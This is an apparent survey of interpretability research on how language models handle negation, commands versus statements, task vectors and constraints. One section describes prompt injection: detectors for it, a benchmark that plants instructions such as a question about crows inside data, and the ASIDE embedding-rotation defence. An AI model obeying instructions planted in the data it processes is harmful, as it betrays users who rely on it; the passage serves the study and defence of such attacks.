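The reversal in early layers reveals something about how negation must work. Let c be +1 if a statement would be true without "not" and −1 if it wouldn't. Then the actual truth value is:

τ = c × p

The model in effect has to multiply polarity and fact. Adding a fixed "not" vector to the activation can't do this, because it shifts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" by the same amount and leaves their order along every direction unchanged. A later, non-linear step has to make the effect of "not" depend on the fact. The growth of t_G in the middle layers is evidence that this happens.

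Truth probes mostly show what an observer can read from a model. Bürger and colleagues did not intervene on t_G and t_P, leaving that for future work. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested by intervention whether models use a product of this kind. Their prompts contain an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must classify the claim as true, false or impossible to determine. Under their hypothesis, the model checks whether the two sentences describe the same event and, if so, multiplies their polarities. A product of +1 means the claim is true, and −1 means it is false.

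In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, negation mostly affected the choice between "true" and "false" when it applied to a relevant assumption. When the prompt contained three assumptions, adding or removing "not" in the relevant one changed Qwen's logit gap between "true" and "false" by 14.29 on average, compared with 0.39 for an irrelevant one.

Doan and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to find parts of the activation that carry each polarity, and swapped them between prompts. To rule out parts that only carried the answer, they included swaps where copying the other prompt's answer would be wrong. Across all these checks, Qwen gave the predicted answer at least 88.1 percent of the time and Phi at least 77.0 percent for the claim's polarity. For the assumption's polarity, the lowest figures were 70.2 and 68.3 percent. They also found a part that carries the product of the two polarities,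 but its effect in a new prompt depended on whether the events matched there. The parts they found also worked for other forms of negation, so they aren't specific to "did not". But four of the seven models they tried scored below 60 percent when the events didn't match, so many models of this size may not use the procedure at all.

A product of this kind is more limited than the construction Zhou and colleagues describe. The model only has to represent which of two answers, true or false, applies to "Paris is not in France", and it doesn't need a state that stands for all the places outside France to do this.

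This also helps explain how a model can judge negated statements well but complete them badly. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, yet probes trained on statements and their opposites generally do well at classifying finished sentences as true or false in the same model. A finished sentence already contains the country, so the model can check it. When the model has to supply the country, association makes the excluded answer more likely, as it does with "frog" in the amphibian prompt.

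## Whether a model tells a command from a statement

A statement such as "Paris is in France" is true or false, but a command such as "Reply in French" is neither, because the speaker is trying to get the listener to do something. The philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed speech act theory, which separates a sentence's content from its illocutionary force, meaning what the speaker does in saying it. The same content can be an order ("Reply in French"), a statement ("You reply in French") or a question ("Do you reply in French?").

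Searle calls acts like ordering "directives". *DRInQ* (2026), a benchmark of what speakers imply in conversation, also counts requesting, prohibiting, advising and seeking information as directives. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) explains that requests and commands are both meant to influence the listener's behaviour, but differ in how binding they are.

Grammatical mood is only a rough guide to what a sentence is used to do. "Could you reply in French?" is grammatically a question but is used as a request, and people also instruct chatbots with bare noun phrases like "Summary in French". A model that detected only imperative verbs would miss these. It would also mistake "Reply in French" for an instruction when the words are part of an email it has to summarise.

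### How wording changes behaviour

Early experiments cast doubt on whether models used instructions as instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had models decide whether one sentence followed from another. Some prompts contained a direct question ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others contained a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes. When given a few solved examples, the models learned just as fast with the irrelevant remark, and with some of the misleading questions, as with a proper instruction.

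The examples showed the models what the task was, so they hardly needed the instruction. In tests without examples, which are fairer, most models did little better than chance, and the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an early instruction-tuned model, did about as well with misleading prompts as with good ones. Only T0++, which was trained on more datasets than the other versions, performed significantly differently with each category of prompt, and even it did surprisingly well with some of the bad ones.

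*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) compared prompts that differed only in grammatical mood. For film reviews, one set contained "Tell me if you find this movie review positive", "You find this movie review positive" and "Do you find this movie review positive?" The table gives the average accuracy over ten prompts in each mood on one of the two film-review datasets. The OPT-IML models are instruction-tuned versions of OPT.

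| Model | Statement (%) | Question (%) | Order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 82.5 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | 65.0 | 88.0 | 76.9 |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | 64.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| OPT 30B | 76.2 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 91.1 | 92.3 | 92.7 |

Prompts phrased as questions or orders usually scored higher than statements, but neither consistently beat the other. On one set of yes/no questions, though, LLaMA scored 72.0 percent with statements and 64.6 percent with orders. Every prompt ended with a line like "Choices: yes or no? Answer:", so even the statements came with a request for an answer. This probably made the differences between moods smaller.

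### Commands and descriptions in four languages

A system message can contain dozens of commands, and they may affect one another. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, studied this using the system message of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and wrote a test message for each of the 22 that could be removed without breaking the assistant. Gemini Flash 2.0 translated the blocks into Mandarin, French and Spanish, while the test messages stayed in English. Mason tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Medium 3.1, with three trials per test.

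Removing any one block from the English system message made Haiku follow the instructions less well overall, while removing one from the Spanish message usually helped. Mason attributes this difference to social register, arguing that models have learned that the imperative carries a different obligation in different languages, so multiple commands reinforce each other in English but compete in Spanish.

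To test this, Mason rewrote three of the Spanish commands as descriptions, changing "Use these tools VERY frequently" to "Frequency of use: very high". Removing pairs of blocks had raised Haiku's score by an average of 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the rewriting, but lowered it by 0.055 afterwards. The instructions now reinforced each other, as they did in English. In a separate experiment on all four models, Mason turned one block into a list of enabled and disabled tools. The variance of that block's score across languages fell by 81 percent, more than for any of the 21 unchanged blocks (p = 0.045). Most of the fall came from Haiku, which had failed the block's test completely in Mandarin and now passed it. Gemini failed the test in every language with either wording.

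These results don't isolate the effect of mood. The rewritten blocks also had a different format, and a labelled list may be clearer than a paragraph. Mason also reports that procedural instructions vary 2.9 times as much across languages as "declarative" ones, but the declarative group includes "Do X" and "Don't do X", which are commands. The three Spanish commands had interfered most, so a second measurement would probably have given less extreme values even without rewriting. The original Spanish effect of 0.010 is close to zero, and Mason did not test whether the English and Spanish effects differ by more than chance.

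The study used only one system message, no native speaker checked the translations, and it tested how blocks interact only on Haiku. In some tests the model judged its own answers, and the paper reports 7 such tests in one place and 18 in another.

The study measures behaviour, not internal states. It suggests that the wording of an instruction matters beyond its content, but the cause could be either a representation of commands or many separate associations with particular words and formats. Mason leaves the search for an attention head that encodes register to future work.

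### What instruction tuning changes inside

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, compared LLaMA and Mistral with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured how much each word of the prompt matters to each word of the response:

importance = P(response word) − P(response word without the prompt word)

They estimated this from gradients, which is faster than removing each word in turn, and used the estimates to score each prompt word's influence over the whole response. On one dataset, instruction words scored 1.46 on average when Vicuna, a tuned version of LLaMA, did what the user wanted, and 0.93 when it didn't. They also scored higher in Vicuna than in the original LLaMA. Instruction tuning therefore seems to make the response depend more on the words that set the task.

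Wu and colleagues also used each attention head's weights to identify pairs of related words. They compared 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", with 3,000 frequent verbs. For each verb, some heads in LLaMA's first eight layers had gained word pairs and others had lost them. Among these heads, the share that had gained pairs averaged 66 percent for the instruction verbs and 50 percent for the frequent verbs. In Mistral's first eight layers, the shares were 69 and 53 percent. The differences in later layers were not statistically significant.

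This is evidence about words rather than grammatical mood, because the analysis uses weights and word embeddings without any sentence. It treats "write" in "Write a poem" and "They write poems" as the same word.

*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) used whole sentences and compared a model's attention with and without an added instruction. The instruction changed attention in both the base LLaMA model and its tuned versions, most of all in early layers. In later layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in the tuned models. A meaningless prefix did not have the same effect.

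*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) later compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, with results consistent with the earlier evidence. It found that their activations were similar on ordinary web text, but that their late layers differed on instructions.

### Few probes for mood

Few researchers seem to have probed for grammatical mood directly. An obvious way to do so would be to train a probe on orders, statements and questions with the same content, then test it on requests like "Could you reply in French?" The closest work concerns questions that share a mood but differ in force.

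In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate rhetorical questions from genuine ones in posts from Twitter and Reddit. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the best probes reached an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.9, and probes trained on one website still scored 0.7 to 0.8 on the other. But the probes disagreed about which questions were most rhetorical. The overlap between their top-ranked examples was often below 0.2, where 1 would mean identical lists, so the transfer between websites may not reflect a single general representation of what a question is for. Some probes responded to a stance that ran through a long argument, and others to the syntax of a single question. Yao and colleagues conclude that models encode rhetorical questions along several directions. The same could be true of commands, which people also express in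 many ways.

Other researchers test whether an instruction is present, mainly to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read.

- *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, trains linear probes on the activation just before the model begins its reply.
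- *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) combines activations with gradients from the attention layers.
- *PRISM* (2026) sets a harder task, in which a second model has to list the prompt's instructions from activations recorded during the reply. It scores both the instructions recovered and the ones invented.

Even a successful detector of this kind might rely on features that planted instructions tend to share, such as an abrupt change of topic, rather than on whether the text is a command.

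### Separating instructions from data

A model that summarises emails should recognise "Please reply urgently" as a request and mention it in the summary, but it shouldn't reply. It therefore has to distinguish instructions for itself from data, the text it is supposed to work on. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, define a score for this. Let s be the task, d the data and x an extra instruction. The model g takes an instruction part and a data part, and D measures how different two distributions of outputs are:

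separation = average of D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))

A model that simply joined the two parts and ignored the boundary would score 0, because moving x would make no difference.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues plant instructions whose answers are easy to spot in the output. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the text ends with "Tell me what a group of crows is called." If "murder" appears in the output, the model has obeyed the sentence instead of analysing it. The practical score takes the planted instructions that the model obeys in the instruction part and measures the share that it doesn't obey when they are in the data. If a model obeys 80 of 100 in the instruction part, and 60 of those 80 in the data as well, its score is 20/80, or 25 percent.

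Nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent on 9,160 such cases. The stronger model in a family often scored worse, perhaps because it was better at doing both tasks at once. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 percent, but the fine-tuned models obeyed only 50.0 percent of the extra instructions in the *instruction* part, down from 67.8 percent.

The low scores are partly due to the set-up. Zverev and colleagues put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user's message, but chatbots are trained to follow users' instructions. When the researchers told GPT-4 explicitly to treat the user's text only as data, its score rose from 20.8 to 95.3 percent. It still followed hundreds of planted instructions, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help write the test.

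### Rotating the data

In an ordinary model, "tell" has the same embedding in a command from the user and in an email, so the model has to work out from context which it is. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, change the embedding itself. The software labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, taking the numbers two at a time:

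(a, b) → (−b, a)

The dot product of the old and new pairs is −ab + ba = 0, so the two versions of a token are at right angles. The rotation keeps the vector's length and adds no trainable weights. The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions and responses, with no examples of attacks.

ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with ordinary models trained on the same data. The comparison was fair because the ordinary models had marker tokens around each part of the prompt and a written explanation of which part was which. On one benchmark of planted instructions, ASIDE lowered the average success rate of attacks from 14.7 to 4.9 percent, but on another, attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded slightly more often with ASIDE.

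An intervention showed that the models use the rotation. When the researchers gave the tokens of a planted instruction unrotated embeddings, the model followed the instruction almost twice as often.

### Whether ordinary models lack the distinction

Probes in the ASIDE study suggest that ordinary models can also tell instructions from data. In the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe could reliably tell instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers, even though the prompts were designed so that individual words wouldn't give the answer away. The same was true of the base model, which had no instruction tuning. With ASIDE, the probe could separate the two perfectly from the start.

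A model may also distinguish the two kinds of token early on without acting on the difference. An older method, ISE, adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them. This too made the two kinds perfectly separable at the start, but separability fell to about the ordinary level in later layers, and the method did not consistently improve behaviour. GPT-4's improvement suggests the same conclusion. Only the prompt changed, not the weights, so the model could probably already distinguish the two parts before the explanation helped it act on the difference.

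The *ASIDE* study also looked for an "instruction" direction in layer 15. In the ordinary model, tokens of planted instructions activated it 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for data tokens in general. Zverev and colleagues count both as errors, and ASIDE reduced them to 15 and 5 percent. But a planted instruction such as "Tell me what a group of crows is called" is a command wherever it appears, so the 39 percent may partly reflect the model recognising commands. The reduction is also hard to interpret because the researchers fitted ASIDE's direction to unrotated instructions and rotated data, so it may largely detect the rotation.

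Recognising a command and deciding whether to obey it are different abilities, and ASIDE supplies only the second. It rotates every token in the data, whether it belongs to a command or a statement, and leaves every token in the instructions unrotated, so its success isn't evidence about whether models represent the difference between commands and statements. The evidence favours the view that ordinary models represent the boundary between instructions and data but use it only weakly. The embedding swap doesn't test this view because it involves a signal that ordinary models don't have. A direct test would take the direction that separates instructions from data in an ordinary model's middle layers, shift a planted command along it towards "data", and check whether the model still answers "murder".

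## How a model represents the task it has been given

A model that recognises "Give the opposite of this word" as a command still has to apply it to the word that follows. It might hold the task in an internal state separate from any particular word. Researchers first found evidence of such a state using prompts with no command. A base model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" can continue with "dirty", because the examples show the task.

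### Extracting a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first ran a simple test on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged the activation at the last token over many prompts with examples of antonyms. When they gave GPT-J new words without examples and added this average at layer 12, it produced the right antonym 24.3 percent of the time.

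The average also contains whatever else the prompts have in common, so the researchers looked for the attention heads that carry the task to the last position:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and the pattern disappears.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
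4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.
5. Add up the average outputs of these heads for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads. It uses the same heads for every task, and only their outputs differ. These heads mostly attend to the answers in the prompt's examples, such as "cold" and "small".

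Todd and colleagues then added the function vector to the activation at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | No examples (%) | With vector (%) | Shuffled examples (%) | With vector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
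| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only the inputs that the model answered correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued the prompt "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x, and gave the antonym within five tokens 0.3 percent of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7 percent of the time with it. With the French vector, the model completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours".

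A vector averaged over many words can't contain the answer for a new word, so the model must compute that answer after a researcher adds the vector. The effect drops sharply when the vector is added in late layers, which suggests that the model needs enough remaining layers to carry out the task. This is good evidence that the model has an internal state it can use to select a task.

The function vector brings out only part of the ability, so other components may also carry the task. The method may also not suit every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced the main findings on Qwen3 but could not get function vectors to work without examples on Gemma 3. The function vector result also doesn't show whether a written instruction produces the same state.

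### From examples to written instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to instructions. They used 50 of the earlier tasks and had Llama-3.1-405B write instructions for each, such as "Map country names to their capitals". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that worked best. Each prompt was one instruction followed by an input such as "Egypt".

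Davidson and colleagues had to find a replacement for the shuffled examples, which was difficult because an instruction has no answers to shuffle. They used three kinds of uninformative text of about the same length and probability as the instruction: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. Unlike a Wikipedia passage, an instruction for another task still signals that there is something to do. The three led to similar sets of heads, so they averaged the results. They kept the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer and summed their outputs to get an instruction vector for each task.

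In the best models, adding this vector to a prompt with no instruction raised average accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent. An actual instruction works much better. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.7 percent with no instruction and 85.1 percent with the five best instructions.

Instruction vectors worked better in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, while vectors from examples worked in both. Yet the instruction vector from a tuned model substantially improved three of the base models, working almost as well there as in the tuned model it came from. It helped the smaller Llama 3.2 base models little or not at all. So some base models can use an internal state that they don't reliably form from an instruction themselves. In the OLMo 2 family, instruction tuning and training on preferred answers each made the vectors more effective, while a final stage of reinforcement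 learning made little difference.

### Different heads for instructions and examples

Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most important heads for examples with the 20 most important for instructions. The two lists shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones, whether tuned or not. The overlap is small but greater than chance. The models have 672 and 1,024 heads respectively, so two random lists of 20 would share less than one on average.

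The heads that mattered only for instructions were several layers deeper than the example heads in the base models, but at about the same depth in the tuned models. The average effect of the top example heads was two to five times that of the top instruction heads, so processing an instruction seems to involve more components than processing examples.

Different heads could still write the same information into the residual stream, so the small overlap doesn't prove that the resulting states differ. Davidson and colleagues also found that each kind of vector worked less well in the other's setting, and that the instruction vector did especially badly on prompts with shuffled examples. On the other hand, the outputs of the shared heads became more similar between instructions and examples in later layers.

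They also added both vectors together at the same layer. In three of the four main models, this worked better than either vector alone, which would be expected if the vectors held different information. But doubling the strength of a single vector might have the same effect, so they also tried adding the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both, so at least part of the benefit comes from the greater strength.

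Finally, Davidson and colleagues swapped heads and outputs, for instance by taking the heads found with instructions but using those heads' outputs on examples. Every mixture did worse than the vector with matching heads and outputs. Instruction heads with outputs from examples mostly lost less accuracy than the reverse, and the researchers conclude that instruction heads are more useful for examples than example heads are for instructions. Their measurements of individual heads can support the opposite reading. Instruction heads had 16 to 25 percent of the effect of the best example heads on examples, while example heads had 28 to 50 percent of the effect of the best instruction heads on instructions. The reported asymmetry depends on comparing absolute effects, which are larger for examples.

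They conclude that the two ways of prompting activate partly overlapping mechanisms and don't produce a common task representation, at least not one that function vectors capture. They acknowledge that their method may have missed a common representation. The evidence is fairly strong that the model takes separate routes to the answer, but weaker that those routes never arrive at the same state.

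### Patching the end of the instruction

Todd and Davidson took their vectors from the last token of the prompt, by which point the model has read both the task and the input. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for a state that forms earlier, after the model reads the instruction but before it reaches the input. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and one with further training on preferred answers.

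Four of the eight tasks form two pairs, and both tasks in a pair use the same inputs. Given an adjective, the model must state its comparative or its antonym, depending on the task. Given an animal, it must state its typical colour or whether it can fly. In the other four tasks, which come from the benchmark BIG-bench, the model must judge an interpretation of a metaphor, decide whether an indirect reply means yes or no, count objects, or pick the sarcastic statement.

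A model can follow an instruction and still get the answer wrong, as when it is asked to name the colour of a flamingo and answers "green". Bigoulaeva and colleagues therefore scored exact answers separately from "instructional accuracy". They used GPT-5-nano to judge instructional accuracy, which counts any answer of the right type, whether or not it is correct. On this measure, most models scored above 50 percent on most tasks, so the researchers had reason to expect that the models represented the instructions.

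To locate the state, they saved the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark. They then replaced the instruction with a single filler token, put the saved activation in the filler's place at one or more layers, and recorded how the right answer moved up the model's ranking of tokens:

gain = 1/(rank with patch) − 1/(rank without patch)

An answer that moves from 10th place to 1st gains 0.9. In the tuned 1-billion-parameter model, the best pairs of layers produced gains of 0.14 for antonyms, 0.08 for comparatives, 0.11 for colours and 0.05 for flying. These gains show that the punctuation mark holds some information about the task that the model can use, but they are too small to support the claim that it holds enough to solve the task. For indirect replies and counting, the gain never exceeded 0.01.

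A linear probe identified the task from the activation at this position with more than 98 percent accuracy across 200 rewordings of each instruction, in both base and tuned models. Together with Davidson's results, this suggests that models already distinguish instructions before tuning trains them to act on the difference reliably.

### Whether the effects of layers add up

Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue that this information is easy to read with a linear method but that the model uses it in a non-linear way. Their main evidence is that patching two layers together often helped more than one would expect from patching each alone:

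effect(layers i and j) ≥ effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

For the question about flying, patching layers 3 and 7 together gained 0.05, while patching either alone gained no more than 0.02. If the effect of layer 3 depends on whether layer 7 is also patched, a researcher who tests one layer at a time will underestimate both. Researchers usually search for important components by testing them one at a time, as in the search behind function vectors.

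However, the evidence that the layers depend on each other like this is weak. For antonyms in the tuned 1-billion-parameter model, patching layer 3 alone gained as much as patching the best pair. The ranking measure can also create this pattern even if each layer adds the same amount to the answer's logit. If patching either layer alone moves an answer from 100th place to 10th, and patching both moves it to 1st, the gains are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.99.

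The statistical test also appears to contain an error. Bigoulaeva and colleagues checked whether the inequality held for each of 100 examples, and presumably meant to compare the share of examples where it held with 0.5. The published test statistics range from about −985 to −4,999 and beyond, which is what one gets by comparing that share with 50 instead. Every pair of layers would pass such a test. The published value for layers 3 and 7 implies that the inequality held in only 39 of the 100 examples. The average effect could still be more than additive if a few examples gained a lot, but the test doesn't show that it is.

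They also traced how information flows from the instruction to the answer without patching anything. For a particular input, they treated each non-linear step in the network as linear, which let them write the output as a sum over paths from token to token. There are far too many paths to list, so they followed each head only to the tokens it attended to most. They kept the paths that would, on their own, put the right answer among the top 100 tokens.

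The end of the instruction was usually the source of more such paths than any other token. The exception was "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'.", where most paths came from the first full stop, at which point the instruction is already complete. Across instructions, the paths mostly used the same heads in early layers and different heads in later ones. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", which determine the later components that process the input. This is consistent with function vectors losing their effect in late layers, but it is based only on observations of the smaller models. One could test it by swapping the vectors of two instructions and checking whether the later heads switch as well.

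### A type of answer or an instruction

All these vectors might encode the expected kind of output rather than the instruction. A state that means "the answer is a capital city", combined with the word "France", is enough to produce "Paris". The logit lens gives this objection some support, since it decodes Todd's vector for capitals to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". When Todd and colleagues built a new vector that matched the original only on its top 100 tokens, it still scored 58.1 percent on capitals, against the original's 83.2 percent.

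For antonyms, though, the rebuilt vector achieved only 4.8 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the original, so the original must contain something besides a list of likely words. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Steerable but Not Decodable* that even vectors with more than 90 percent accuracy favour incoherent sets of tokens, and concludes that they encode a computation rather than an answer. This evidence is weak because the vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, where the logit lens rarely decodes anything, so they could encode a type of answer in a form that the lens can't decode. The test prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the vector may partly have strengthened an instruction already in the prompt.

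Bigoulaeva's pairs of tasks don't establish whether a vector represents the task or only the type of answer, because the two tasks in each pair call for different types, such as a colour for one and "yes" or "no" for the other. A vector that only made "yes" and "no" more likely would raise the right answer's rank without helping the model choose between them. Instructional accuracy doesn't resolve this either, since it scores only the type of answer.

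A proper control needs instructions that share the same inputs and possible answers. It should also vary the form of the answer while keeping the task the same. One could take vectors from the three instructions below and add each to the bare list "Italy, Russia, France".

| Instruction behind the vector | Prediction if it encodes only the type of answer | Prediction if it encodes the task |
|---|---|---|
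| Name the first country | any of the three | Italy |
| Name the last country | any of the three | France |
| Give the letter of the first country | a letter | Italy |

Todd and colleagues have a result that bears on the choice between first and last. They combined three function vectors to make one for a new task, naming the capital of the last country in a list:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

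When asked for the capital of the last country in lists like "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", GPT-J got 60 percent right with this vector and 32 percent with ten examples. A vector that meant only "capital city" would be right about one time in five if the model had no preference among the countries. But the model may favour the last country because it is the most recent, and ruling that out would require a vector for the first country's capital to succeed on the same lists. Other combinations failed, such as the one for translating the last word into French, which got 6 percent.

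Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, took function vectors for the antonym task from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. They added each vector while Llama 3.1 70B was processing the word "salty" in an English prompt that mixed antonyms with translations. The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French vector mostly promoted the beginnings of French antonyms. The multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one. These results show that a function vector can carry the form of the answer as well as the task, and that the form can outweigh the task.

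They also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same task, whatever the form of the prompt. The sum of these heads' outputs raised "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three kinds of prompt. In each model, at most 4 of the top 20 such heads were also among the top 20 for function vectors. These sums may be the kind of common representation that Davidson's method would miss, because it selects heads by their effect on the answer. However, they only strengthened a task already in the prompt and had almost no effect on a prompt without it.

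*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) crossed five tasks with three prompt formats and found a small part of the activation that groups prompts by task and not by format. This part scored 0.411 for task and −0.007 for format, where 1 is perfect grouping and 0 is none. Like the work of Opiełka and colleagues, the paper studied tasks that the model infers from examples. For written instructions, the evidence so far indicates that models form a state that helps select the task, but the experiments haven't separated the instruction itself from the type of answer it calls for.

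## Whether a model represents constraints and its own compliance

People often add constraints to a request such as "Describe Paris", like "answer in French", "use three sentences" or "include the word 'river'". Because the same constraint can go with almost any request, researchers can measure what it adds to the activations. A model might represent the constraint itself, and it might separately represent whether its reply complies.

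### Turning a constraint into a vector

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same requests plus a constraint, for example that the output be valid JSON, a format for structured data. They computed the difference of means between the two sets of activations at the last token of the prompt, which should cancel out whatever is specific to Messi. They scaled this vector to length 1, called the result u, and added it at one layer and every token position while the model answered new requests. For constraints on format, they set the strength separately at each position:

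strength = average of (activation with constraint · u) − current activation · u

If prompts that ask for JSON average 8 along u and the current activation is at 3 (both numbers are invented), the method adds 5u.

The tests used instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. When the prompt didn't mention the format constraint, about 10 percent of replies met it by chance, for instance by containing no commas. Steering raised this to about 30 percent. Writing the constraint in the prompt instead raised it to 60 to 90 percent, and adding steering to the written constraint clearly helped only two of the four models. The vector therefore contains some information about the constraint, but much less than the written instruction does.

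The logit lens maps the JSON vector to an opening bracket and brace, the German vector to common words like "die" and "im", and the Urdu vector to "Pakistan" and "Islam". The German vector might work just by making German words more probable, since once some German appears, more is likely to follow. The method did poorly when replies had to end with a different sentence for each prompt, probably because averaging across prompts removed the specific sentence.

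Stolfo and colleagues made a single vector for length from instructions such as "The answer should be brief". In one example, Phi-3 wrote a film plot of 324 words without steering and one of 23 words at the highest strength. The vector also helped Phi-3 keep to written limits of one to five sentences by making its replies shorter. But the researchers used the same vector at the same strength for all five limits, so it can't have represented "three" as opposed to "four".

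To make a model include a particular word, a vector for that word was computed from only 20 prompts. Adding the vector made the word appear more often, and subtracting it made the word rarer. A vector made from prompts that forbid a word also made the word more likely. These results don't require a representation of "include this word", because a vector that only raises the word's logit would have the same effect. The two would differ once the word has appeared, when the constraint has been met but a vector that only raises the logit still makes the word more likely.

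Vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models also steered the base models. In the 2-billion-parameter version, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. This agrees with what Davidson and colleagues found for instruction vectors.

Emphasising a constraint more strongly can also worsen performance on the rest of the task. Kang and Kim (2026) report in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* that a method that increases attention to the instruction raised compliance with a required format on maths problems from 79.2 to 98.8 percent, but lowered correct answers from 82.7 to 38.0 percent. Their own method, which accepts a steered token only if the unsteered model also gives it a reasonably high probability, reached 99.1 percent on format and 86.9 percent on correct answers.

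### How many features an instruction engages

A sparse autoencoder can break an instruction's effect into candidate features. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, did this for translation, summarising and including a keyword. They wrote each instruction in six ways, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, because a vector made from one wording barely worked for another. They then compared 800 pairs of prompts with and without the instruction and scored each feature:

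score = share of pairs where the feature is off without the instruction and on with it

The steering method added the k highest-scoring features to the activation at the last token, each at its usual strength. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the output followed the instruction fully ("strict") or only partly ("loose").

Adding one feature never made the model translate into French, even when that feature was active on words about languages and translation. Accuracy stayed near zero with fewer than five features, peaked at 15 features (about 25 percent strict and 70 percent loose), and declined as the number approached 30.

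He et al. conclude that an instruction consists of several high-level concepts, but their use of 15 features is weak evidence for this. They note that autoencoders tend to split one concept into several features. Adding features also makes the total push larger, so a single feature may have failed because the push was too small. Some of the 15 also look irrelevant, such as the 14th, which favours "here" and "Below", and the 15th, which favours fragments of code.

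They also found that steering worked best in the last layer, where loose accuracy was 64 percent, compared with 33 percent one layer earlier. When they steered in still earlier layers, the model mostly produced repetitive text. The second-ranked feature in Gemma 2 2B's last layer favours "French" and "France". The closest matching feature three layers earlier also favours "English" and "Spanish".

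This doesn't mean that the model represents the instruction in the last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the activation and converts it to logits. Apart from the rescaling, a vector added there changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, regardless of the sentence to be translated. It can make "French" or French words more probable, but there are no later layers in which it could start a translation procedure. One output that counted as loosely following the instruction contains the words "French translation" and then continues in English. Where the model did write French, the first few French words may have led it to continue in French. Function vectors, by contrast, lose their effect when added in late layers.

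Accuracy was also higher when the instruction came after the content (23 percent strict and 64 percent loose) than when it came first (14 and 47 percent), and the relevant features were more strongly and consistently active. This may be because an instruction at the end includes the last token or is directly next to it, whereas an instruction at the start is separated from that token by the whole text.

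### Reading constraints from the reply

These vectors come from the end of the prompt. *PRISM* instead uses Qwen3.5-9B's activations at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of its reply. A second copy of Qwen, with a small set of additional trained weights, turns these activations into a list of instructions. On 1,000 test prompts, the lists covered an average of 76.7 percent of the instructions, and 2.0 percent of the listed items had no support in the prompt or reply.

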